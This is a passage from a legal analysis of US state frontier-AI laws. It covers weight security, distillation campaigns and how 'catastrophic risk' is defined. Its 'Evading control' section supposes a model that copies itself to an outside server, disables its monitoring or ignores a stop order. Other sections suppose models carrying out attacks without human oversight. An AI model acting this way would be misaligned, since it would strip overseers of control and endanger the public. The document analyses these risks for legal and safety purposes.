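Recent evidence supports the critics' view that a state could probably succeed. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that used a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The scale measures how well a developer protects its weights from theft or tampering, whether digital or physical. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarized the findings. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, where a developer can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled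 hackers working for a government. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to protect against state-backed attackers.

Accounts of the report differ slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also places both companies "at or just below" level 3, while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) places them below it. The difference matters little for defense against a state, since even level 3 would not be enough.

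The rating warrants caution because it comes from unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic also objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. An outside reviewer could miss weaknesses as easily as strong controls.

Anthropic's own statements are better evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer met that standard.

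Weights are probably harder to protect during training than after release. A training run uses thousands of chips and produces a series of checkpoints, and many engineers need access to repair faults and test the model. Once the model is finished, the company can keep the weights on fewer servers that only answer requests, although older checkpoints may remain in storage.

The enacted laws set no minimum level of security, so a developer can admit in its framework that it cannot stop a nation-state attacker. Under SB 1047, the same admission could have helped either side in court. California would have pointed out that the bill named advanced persistent threats, and the developer would have answered that "reasonable" cannot mean a level of security no company has reached.

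Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it. If she is right, the industry's current practice is a poor guide to what is reasonable. Level 5 security might also slow research so much that no company would adopt it unless its competitors had to.

### Failed attempts

A developer's defenses may block an intruder at the login page, or the intruder may enter the network but never find the weights. Neither event is a critical safety incident, because the theft entry requires both an injury and unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of the weights. A developer therefore does not have to notify California, New York or Illinois of a failed theft of weights.

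A break-in that reaches only a company's code does not meet the definition, because code is not a model weight. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employee accounts in July 2026 and gained access to the company's internal code. An intruder might use what it learned from such code to reach a checkpoint later.

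Duties that do not depend on an incident can still apply. If a large developer states in its framework that nobody can enter the training systems without a physical security key, and an intruder gets in with only a stolen password, the attempt has exposed a violation. The laws do not require a developer to promise in its framework that it will investigate every serious attempt, but a developer that makes this promise must keep it.

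The ban on misleading statements can apply if a developer tells the public that nobody has ever got past its defenses after intruders have reached its training systems. An employee whose managers ignore repeated intrusions may be able to report the intrusions under the whistleblower rules if the danger to the public is serious enough.

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act came closer to covering attempted theft. Both treated the "critical failure" of technical or administrative controls as a separate kind of incident, subject to the same tests of increased risk as theft. An intruder who disabled the controls around a checkpoint but left without copying it could have triggered a report. An attempt that the controls stopped would not have been reportable under that category.

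A practical reason to leave out most attempts is that large companies face them constantly, and an agency that received a report of each one would struggle to find the serious ones. But a near miss can reveal a method that the same attackers may try on another developer, and the enacted laws give the state no regular way to learn about near misses.

### Distillation and extraction

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without breaking into the developer's systems, through a method called distillation. It sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can also have the stronger model write out its reasoning step by step, or grade answers, and use the results in training. The new model has different weights and may have a different architecture, but it acquires some of the same abilities.

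Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that do it with a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of training a model on ChatGPT's answers, as MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* noted while the first RAISE Act awaited the governor's decision.

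More detailed accusations followed in February, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described campaigns by DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By Anthropic's count, they had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

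Many of the individual requests looked harmless, but Anthropic identified the campaigns from their volume and repetition, and from technical records that it matched to the companies and in some cases to particular staff. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. Distillation of this kind usually begins after release, because outsiders cannot send questions to a model still in training.

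In September, two US security agencies and the FBI made similar accusations against six companies. Their warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. It said the six had taken billions of tokens (pieces of text) from US models since at least late 2024. Closing accounts will not stop all of this. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that companies can also buy records of conversations from third parties, which is harder to prevent than questioning the models directly.

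Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the episode to argue for export controls it has long supported. The government's advisory gives independent weight to the accusations, though some of its details are puzzling. For example, it dates DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, among the models involved. The advisory's general finding doesn't depend on that date.

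The laws cover distillation if it counts as unauthorized access to, or exfiltration of, model weights. The campaigns were clearly unauthorized, because they broke the developers' terms of use. The best argument that they involved access is that the weights produce every answer, so anyone who gets an answer is using the weights indirectly. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce the model's abilities, the developer has lost much of what made the weights valuable.

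The argument that asking a model questions counts as access to its weights does not fit the text of the laws well. They define weights as numbers. A customer who sends questions never sees those numbers, and no copy of them leaves the developer's server. If asking a question counted as access, someone who borrowed a friend's password to get homework help would have had unauthorized access to the weights.

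Two older bills, SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, listed unauthorized access to weights and unauthorized use of the model in separate entries. The entry on use might have covered some distillation. The RAISE Act's entry required the use to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards could be used to argue that distillation did so. SB 1047 was narrower, covering only unauthorized use "to cause or materially enable critical harm". The enacted laws have no entry for unauthorized use.

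Some rarer kinds of model extraction come closer to theft of weights. The attacker chooses questions so that the exact numerical outputs reveal some of the model's weights. Researchers have recovered a small part of some commercial language models this way. Because the statutes define a weight as a single parameter, an attacker who recovers some of these numbers has arguably exfiltrated weights without ever entering the server. The incident would still be reportable only if it resulted in an injury.

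Distillation could also matter under the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes risk from a developer's "deployment" of a frontier model. In California, New York and Illinois, that deployment must contribute to a disaster involving "a frontier model", which need not be the same model. If a company could foresee that a competitor would distill its model and that the copy might help someone make a biological weapon, the company might have to address that risk in its framework. But the copy would have to be a frontier model, and it might not be, because distillation takes less computing. In Connecticut, the disaster must involve "the frontier model", which suggests that it must be the developer's own model.

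### Distilled models as products

The first RAISE Act mentioned distillation by name, but only to count some distilled models as frontier models, so that their makers would have to meet its safety rules. It did not list distillation as an incident or forbid it.

The act defined "knowledge distillation" as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The smaller model counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million and the larger model had used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. Without this rule, a developer could have avoided the act by selling only a distilled version of its largest model. MultiState gave OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of the small commercial models that developers often make by distillation.

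The rule would also have applied to a competitor's unauthorized copy. The NSA, CISA and FBI cite a publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million for DeepSeek and call it misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The act counted only the cost of computing for the final training run, so a model with a cost of $5.6 million would have been just above the $5 million threshold. DeepSeek would have had duties only if it had also spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Those duties would have protected the public from the copy but given OpenAI or Anthropic no remedy for the copying.

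S8828 removed the distillation rule when it replaced the article. The computing used to train a larger model does not count toward a distilled model that starts from fresh weights, so New York, like California and Illinois, now treats the distilled model as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The theft entry in those three states does not apply when someone steals the weights of a small distilled model from a large developer, even if the small model is nearly as capable as the large one. Connecticut's wording covers those weights because it refers to any foundation model.

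## Deciding whether a harm is large enough and of the right kind

When the harm comes from a model's own conduct, most of the developer's duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". California, New York and Illinois define it in the same words, which break down into six tests:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. Something the developer does with a frontier model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) would contribute materially to the harm.
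3. The harm is large enough: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, a frontier model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a listed crime with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.
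6. No exclusion applies.

A risk has to pass all six tests. The acts define "property", "deploy" and "frontier model", but none of the three defines "foreseeable", "material", "serious injury", "single incident", "expert-level", "meaningful", "cyberattack" or "evading". Developers, and eventually courts, will have to interpret those terms. The text of SB 53 in AGORA directs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which could help the state in a close case.

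California's whistleblower rules use a second version of the definition, which replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee may therefore report a danger from one of the developer's smaller general-purpose models, even though the framework doesn't have to address that model.

### How likely the harm has to be

A foreseeable and material risk need not be a probable one, but the statutes give no percentage and no method for working one out.

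"Foreseeable" is the easier word. It normally refers to what a reasonable developer would expect, so a company cannot escape the test by failing to look for risks. A company's own test results can also count against it. The July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes an OpenAI document from that April, which said the company's models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A developer that publishes such a finding could hardly argue later that the risk was unforeseeable.

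Developers must report harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes, but a risk counts as catastrophic only if it was foreseeable. If a model killed 60 people in a way that no reasonable developer would have predicted, this part of the incident definition arguably would not apply, although the part on loss of control might.

"Material" is harder to interpret, because it could refer to likelihood alone or to likelihood and severity together. If it means reasonably likely, a 1 in 10 chance of 60 deaths counts, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths does not. If severity matters too, there is a stronger case for counting the second risk, because its expected toll (probability multiplied by deaths) is 100, against 6 for the first.

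Weighing a harm's probability and magnitude together seems the better reading. A law about catastrophes would make little sense if it excluded the worst ones because they were unlikely. Securities law offers some support by analogy. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should be based on expected harm, and that the harm AI adds should be kept separate from the harm that would happen anyway. Suppose a type of attack that kills 1,000 people has a 0.2% chance of happening in a given year without a certain model, and a 0.5% chance with it. The model raises the expected number of deaths from 2 to 5, an increase of 3. A developer who calculated that increase might still not know whether the risk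 was legally material.

For now, large developers mostly decide for themselves which harms are large enough, since their frameworks must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Those thresholds may not match the statute's. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticized one developer for describing severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, without giving a probability for any specific risk. A company that kept such a high threshold could overlook an attack that seriously injured 300 people, which is well above the legal threshold.

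While the bill was pending, Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected that the standard "lacks clear and objective thresholds" and left room for subjective judgments by regulators and whistleblowers. Its letter is reprinted in a floor analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The objection is fair about the word "material" but less fair about the whole definition, which contains two exact numbers. The association also quotes the phrase "materially likely", which appears in neither the July 8 definition nor the enacted one.

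The vagueness matters less because SB 53 does not make a developer pay for every catastrophe its model contributed to. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that Senator Wiener ended one message announcing the July version with "No liability". A developer that misjudges a risk in good faith faces legal exposure mainly if it breaks its own framework or fails to file a required document.

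### The developer's part in the harm

The definition names four activities that can contribute to a catastrophe. "Development" plainly includes training, "storage" includes keeping the weights, and "use" includes the company's own work with the model. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from this internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

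"Deployment" covers giving outsiders the model to use, copy, modify or build into their own software. It excludes sharing a model mainly for outsiders to develop or evaluate, and the Illinois General Assembly added research to that exception. An accident during an outside test could still result from the company's "development" of the model, so the exception may exclude few harms.

A company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download has deployed the model. If a stranger then trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests and uses the altered copy to make a weapon for an attack, publishing the weights may have contributed materially to that attack. The stranger's crime does not automatically break the causal link between the publication and the harm.

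The contribution has to be material, but it need not be the main cause. The law firm Goodwin (2025) paraphrased the test as a risk that the developer's use of a model "could cause" the harm, which sounds stricter than the statute. California courts apply a comparable test in injury cases, where the defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm, not a remote or trivial one. If those cases are a guide, finding the software flaw an attacker used would be a material contribution by a model, but correcting the spelling in the ransom note would not.

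### Counting people and dollars

The casualty threshold is "more than 50 people". On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries are enough. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an attack that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold.

A "serious injury" must be worse than the "bodily injury" that makes a theft of weights reportable, but a broken arm or lasting psychological harm might or might not count as serious.

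The property threshold needs the same care. Suppose a model acting without supervision steals exactly $1 billion from a bank. The loss is not "more than" $1 billion, so the theft falls outside the definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an otherwise useful summary, gives the thresholds as "50 or more" people and "at least $1 billion", so a reader who relied on it would get this case wrong.

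The exact boundary matters more for incident reports than for planning. A developer that assesses a risk in advance can only estimate the damage, and an estimate of $700 million to $1.5 billion includes outcomes above the $1 billion threshold. The acts also don't set a date for valuing the loss. If the model had stolen cryptocurrency, the loss could rise above $1 billion and fall below it on the same day.

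"Property" includes intangible property, which should cover money, data and trade secrets. It is less clear whether it covers lost business. If an attack shuts down a payment network for three days, shops might lose $2 billion in sales even though the attacker didn't damage or take anything. The shops could argue that the lost income was their property, but the more usual view is that sales that were never made are not property.

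Neither figure comes from an agreed measure of catastrophe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers had to assess a claim about "severe harm", a term Google DeepMind had not defined. They looked at the RAISE Act and at a British government scale, on which severe harm means billions of pounds, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They settled on more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Their figure for money matches the statutes, but an attack that seriously injured 60 people would meet the statutory threshold and still be too small to meet the reviewers' definition.

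Cases where a huge risk produces a smaller harm are harder to decide. Suppose a group uses a model to make a pathogen that could kill thousands, and the police stop the attack after ten deaths. The danger was a catastrophic risk, and a large developer's framework should have addressed it, but it is less clear that the developer must report the attack. The incident definition refers to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and sets no minimum for the harm. The state could argue that the risk was catastrophic and that harm resulted. The developer could answer that an attack with more than 50 victims never materialized. The state's argument fits the words slightly better. It also suits the purpose of a reporting system, since the authorities would want to know about ten deaths from a new pathogen.

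### What counts as a single incident

The harm must come from "a single incident", so small harms from separate incidents are not added together merely because the same model caused them. Suppose a model acting without supervision breaks into insulin pumps over several months and seriously injures 60 people, one in each of 60 attacks. If each attack is a separate incident, none comes near the threshold, even though the total is above 50.

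The state could argue that the 60 attacks were one incident because they had one cause. Courts have struggled with this kind of question in insurance cases. After September 11, 2001, insurers disputed whether the two plane strikes on the World Trade Center were one "occurrence" or two, and juries gave different answers for different policies. Sixty attacks on the same afternoon through the same flaw would look much more like one incident than 60 attacks spread over a spring and summer.

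The bill's history makes it harder for the state to argue that a months-long series of linked attacks is a single "incident". Until at least July 2025, the definition covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and most people would call such a series a course of conduct. Lawmakers then deleted "scheme" and "course of conduct", so a court that read "incident" broadly enough to include the series would be restoring coverage that the legislature had removed.

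The deletion matters most for fraud and theft, where losses tend to build up. A model that stole $10 million from each of 150 banks over a year would take $1.5 billion in all, and the developer could still say that no single incident exceeded $10 million.

### Help with weapons

The weapons part is the only one of the three that can apply when a person is in charge throughout. If someone asks a model how to make a nerve agent, follows its instructions and releases it, that person has directed every step, but the model has still given the help that the definition describes.

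That help must be "expert-level", which could describe either the quality of the advice or the ability it gives the recipient. The difference matters when the recipient is already an expert. A model that saves a trained virologist a week of work may give advice as good as a colleague's without enabling the virologist to do anything new. The text applies "expert-level" to the assistance, not the recipient, so the term probably describes the quality of the advice.

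The July analysis explained the idea by comparing a frontier model with a search engine. A search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. The analysis for the September hearing, also by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without special training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also explained how to make the pathogens and named DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. That comes close to the help an expert accomplice would provide, although carrying out a protocol in a laboratory is much harder than reading it.

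The committee's chemical example involves a system that its own bill would not cover. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. SB 53 and its counterparts apply only to general-purpose models, and this system was built solely to design drugs.

The definition also omits weapons outside the four types. If a model gives expert help with a truck bomb made from ordinary explosives, and the bomb kills 200 people, the weapons part does not apply. The part on unsupervised crime does not apply either, because a person built and set off the bomb. The deaths would count only if the model had escaped somebody's control.

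### Attacks and crimes without human oversight

The second kind of conduct covers cyberattacks and four crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft. For the crimes, the test is whether a person who did the same thing would be guilty of one of them. Theft includes getting property by lying (theft by false pretense). In either case the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

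A cyberattack falls outside the definition if a person directs it throughout, even if the model does most of the technical work. For example, a gang might use a model to destroy $2 billion worth of data and equipment, twice the threshold, while one member chooses each target, reads the model's suggestions and approves every step. This attack is excluded because the text requires only that the oversight be human, and a criminal's supervision meets that requirement as well as the developer's would.

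Now suppose the same person picks a target, starts the model and goes to bed. By morning the model has broken in on its own and done the same $2 billion of damage. A human began the attack but did not oversee it, so the definition probably applies.

Most real cases will fall between these two. A person might check on the model every few hours, watch its activity scroll by too fast to follow, or approve each stage without understanding it. "Meaningful" suggests that a person must know roughly what the model is doing and be able to change it, so approvals given without reading would not count. But a developer could argue that anyone who can stop an attack and chooses not to is supervising it.

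The short list of crimes leaves out arson, kidnapping and manslaughter, among others. But if a model started a fire by hacking a factory's controls, that could qualify as a cyberattack.

Applying criminal law to a model also raises the problem of intent, because murder and theft both require a guilty state of mind. Suppose a model that runs a chemical plant closes the wrong valve and kills 60 workers. A human who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, or of nothing, but not of murder. The accident would therefore fall outside this part of the definition. If the model had closed the valve as part of a plan to kill the workers, a court would have to decide what it means for software to have a plan, and the acts contain no guidance on that.

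### Evading control

The part about models that evade the control of their developer or user requires no criminal purpose or particular weapon. Clear examples would be a model that copies itself to an outside server, turns off its monitoring software, or keeps running after an operator orders it to stop. If the model at the chemical plant had ignored the operators' commands to reopen the valve, this part might cover the deaths even though no listed crime had taken place.

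Chamber of Progress called the evasion of human control a "highly abstract" risk and asked for technical criteria. The boundary is unclear for minor cases. Models often misread instructions or do a task differently from how the user wanted, and nobody would call every such error an evasion of control. "Evading" suggests that the model gets around an attempt to direct or stop it. The size threshold also excludes ordinary failures to follow instructions, because very few of them could injure 51 people.

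A stolen model that obeys the thief does not fit this wording well. Its developer lost control of it because a person took it, and the model did not evade anything. The thief may also count as the model's "user".

### What the exclusions remove

Three exclusions are part of the definition of catastrophic risk, and a separate section of each act deals with share prices.

The first exclusion covers information that a model outputs if the public can get it in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A model creates no catastrophic risk by repeating a textbook's account of how a toxin works. The form is no longer similar if the model combines facts from 200 papers into working instructions, or if it answers questions about why a particular batch failed, which no book does.

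Because the other source cannot be a foundation model, a developer cannot excuse its model on the grounds that a competitor's model gives the same answer. Otherwise, once one company had released dangerous instructions, all the others would be excused. The text doesn't specify whether a web page on which somebody has posted a chatbot's answer counts as another source, or whether a paper behind an expensive paywall is "publicly accessible". The exclusion applies only to information, so it doesn't cover a model that carries out an attack, even by a well-known method.

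The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the military uses a model in a lawful cyber operation that destroys $5 billion of an enemy's property, the risk of that damage is not legally a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments, and it does not cover unlawful federal conduct, although a state court might be reluctant to rule on a military operation. Separately, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

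The exclusion for other software applies when a model is combined with another program and does not materially contribute to the harm. For example, it would apply if an attacker ran a conventional hacking tool that did all the damage and used a model only to translate the tool's menus. The exclusion adds little to the main definition, which already requires a material contribution. It probably reassures developers, since other companies build their models into thousands of products.

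Under the New York State Senate text, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. The rule has its own section, titled "Loss of equity", and California and Illinois have the same rule. Suppose an unsupervised attack on a manufacturer causes $200 million in repairs, and the company's shares lose $3 billion when the news comes out. Only the $200 million counts, so the attack is $800 million short of the $1 billion threshold.

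The exclusion does not cover the theft of shares. If a model took $2 billion of stock out of investors' accounts, the investors would have lost the shares themselves, not just some of their value. The exclusion also does not mention bonds or cryptocurrency. If an attack halved the price of a digital currency, its holders could argue that the fall counts as damage to property, because lawmakers would not have needed to exclude equity unless a fall in price could otherwise count. That argument has some force, though legislatures often add exclusions just to be safe.

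### How the California wording changed in 2025

New York and Illinois adopted a definition that California had revised several times during SB 53's last two months as a bill. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments on July 8, July 17, September 2 and September 5. The July 17 version included the changes the Assembly committee had agreed to the day before.

| Part of the definition | July 8 | July 17 | Enacted text (September 5) | Overall effect |
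|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 | Wider |
| Property | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | The same, but loss of equity value does not count | Narrower for share prices |
| Event | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | The same | "Single incident" | Narrower |
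| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | The same | Carrying one out with no meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
| Crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with "limited human intervention" | The same four crimes, with no meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
| Models | Any foundation model of a large developer | The same | Frontier models only | Narrower |
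| Exclusions | None in the definition | None in the definition | Public information, lawful federal activity, other software | Narrower |

The parts on weapons and on evading control stayed the same in substance throughout. The change from "rights in money or property" to "property" probably made little difference, because money is property. The committee still used the older phrase in its September commentary.

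The earlier versions would have led to different answers in three of the four numerical cases above, assuming each case meets the remaining tests.

| Event | July 8 | July 17 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $2 billion cyberattack that a person directs throughout | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 60 people seriously injured in 60 linked attacks | Not covered, because the total is below 101 | Covered as a course of conduct | Probably not covered |
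| A $3 billion fall in share value with $200 million in repairs | Arguable | Arguable | Not covered |
| A loss of exactly $1 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The committee did not mention in its July summary that its amendments halved the casualty figure. The change is modest because it affects only incidents with 51 to 100 victims. The human oversight condition excludes cyberattacks of any size if a person stays in charge, as people have for most of the history of computer crime.

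## Drafting choices that widen or narrow the harms covered

Since 2024, state legislators have written bills with several alternatives to the definition of catastrophic risk that California, New York and Illinois share. Some of those bills failed and others are pending. Their definitions differ in how much harm they require, which conduct they list and what role a human may play in that conduct.

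### How large the harm must be

| Text | People | Property |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, but not for weapons |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025; Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| Michigan HB 4668; Illinois HB 3506 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
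| The four enacted laws; Massachusetts Senate text; Illinois HB 4705 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

SB 1047 had the lowest dollar threshold, but that threshold applied only to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. For weapons, the text in AGORA required mass casualties, which it did not define. If someone used a model's help to spread radioactive dust over a business district, and the cleanup cost $5 billion but nobody was hurt, the weapons provision in SB 1047 would not have applied. The enacted laws would count the damage because their property threshold also applies to weapons.

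The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, noticed this gap in an early version of the bill. Its letter appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April 2024 hearing. The institute asked for the bill to count property damage from weapons and to drop the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and crimes, which it called "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in preliminary testing. It argued that developers should address a model's ability to help attack critical infrastructure whether or not the damage would verifiably exceed $500 million. The final bill kept the threshold but also covered cyberattacks and crimes that cause mass casualties.

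The institute's point about testing is strong. A test may show that a model can break into the software that runs a water system, but the cost of an attack depends on which system the attacker chooses and how quickly engineers restore it. Moving the threshold from $1 billion to $500 million would therefore change little about what a developer tests, but it would matter more after an attack, when someone can add up the losses.

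New Jersey's pending bill, A5275, and its Senate companion, S4446, set a threshold of 25 deaths, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 article from disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers. An attack that killed 30 people and injured nobody else would meet that threshold but no other numerical threshold in the table. But if New Jersey's threshold counts only deaths, as the article's description suggests, an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 300 would meet every numerical threshold in the table except New Jersey's.

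Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) sets the Michigan figure at $1 billion ("$1,000,000,000.00"), but the House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis by the legislature's nonpartisan staff, gives it as "$1.0 million". The analysis is wrong, and anyone who relied on it would think the bill covered a fairly ordinary ransomware attack.

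Inflation also lowers the real value of fixed dollar thresholds. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures each year with California's consumer prices, but the definitions in the enacted laws have no such adjustment, so their coverage will slowly widen. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today.

A drafter must also decide whether to count separate harms together. The enacted laws require a single incident, and Michigan HB 4668 and Illinois HB 3506 refer to "an incident". SB 1047 counted a "series of cyberattacks" together. The earlier print of the RAISE Act does not mention an incident in its definition of critical harm, so a model that stole $10 million from each of 150 banks would arguably have met its $1 billion threshold. Adding up losses covers slow harms that are just as costly as sudden ones. However, a popular model might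 eventually pass any fixed total through thousands of unrelated small crimes, which would not be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

### A closed list or an open one

All these definitions require the harm to come about in certain ways, but SB 1047 ended its list with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. That clause could have covered both the radioactive dust and a truck bomb made from ordinary explosives with a model's expert help. The enacted laws don't cover the truck bomb, however many people it kills.

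The case for an open list is that nobody can name every way a new technology might cause a disaster, and a legislature may take years to add one it missed. But a developer cannot easily test for a harm that nobody has described. Chamber of Progress complained that the early version of SB 1047, which had a similar clause, made developers guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones".

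Courts would probably have read the clause narrowly, because judges usually take general words that follow a list to cover only things of the same kind as those listed. The truck bomb is similar enough to the listed weapons to be covered, but a stock market crash set off by a model's bad advice probably is not. Vagueness was still a more serious problem in SB 1047 than it would be in the enacted California law. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a company would have needed to know what counted as critical harm before it could lawfully launch a product.

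A legislature could instead keep a closed list of harms and let an agency add to it. None of the bills compared here does that. Illinois HB 4705 would let the attorney general update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer by rule, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

The choice of which crimes to cover also widens or narrows a law, though by less. The enacted laws name murder, assault, extortion and theft. SB 1047, Michigan HB 4668, Illinois HB 3506 and the earlier print of the RAISE Act cover any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding such a crime. That broader wording would include arson, kidnapping and many kinds of manslaughter.

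The wider wording also suits software better in one respect. A court would struggle to find a guilty state of mind in a model that closes the wrong valve at a chemical plant, but it could judge gross negligence from what the model did, because that mostly concerns how far conduct fell below a reasonable standard. The drawback is that a developer would have to plan for much of the criminal code rather than four familiar crimes.

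### How much a human may be involved

Unlike the enacted laws, Michigan HB 4668 covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", so it applies even if a person makes every decision.

Illinois HB 3506 reached the same wording through an amendment. The introduced bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, listed "a cyber-attack" without qualification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which a House committee adopted that March, added the words about the model conducting or assisting in the attack. It also replaced "non-trivial risk" with "material risk", which probably excludes some small risks that the first version would have covered.

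The table applies each wording to an attack that destroys $2 billion worth of data and equipment.

| Wording | A person directs every step | A person starts the model and goes to bed |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668; Illinois HB 3506 as amended | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047 | Covered if the target is critical infrastructure | Probably covered, whatever the target |
| RAISE Act, earlier print ("limited human intervention") | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
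| Enacted laws; Massachusetts Senate text ("no meaningful human oversight") | Not covered | Probably covered |

SB 1047 covered a model's help with a cyberattack if the model gave "precise instructions", but only for attacks on systems whose loss would seriously harm the state's security, economy or health.

"Limited" and "no meaningful" also lead to different answers. If the attacker wakes up once, reads a summary of what the model has done and tells it to move to another target, that intervention is limited but meaningful. The earlier RAISE print would probably still apply, while the enacted wording might not.

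The best argument for "assisted by" is that criminals usually stay in charge of their attacks. A model can make one criminal as productive as a large team without acting alone, and the victims lose just as much. The argument against it is that "assisted" has no obvious lower limit, so it covers even an attack in which a model only corrected the grammar in a fraudulent email.

Michigan HB 4668 and Illinois HB 3506 partly address this objection with the same rule as the earlier RAISE print. Harm inflicted by another person counts only if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely". Correcting an email would rarely meet that test. The Michigan bill oddly lists the rule as the fourth item in its list of incidents, but a court would probably still read it as a limit on the other three.

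### Whether to define "cyberattack"

Of the four states, only Connecticut defines a cyberattack in its frontier provisions. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's text, a cyberattack means accessing a computer, network or stored information "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", and impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system.

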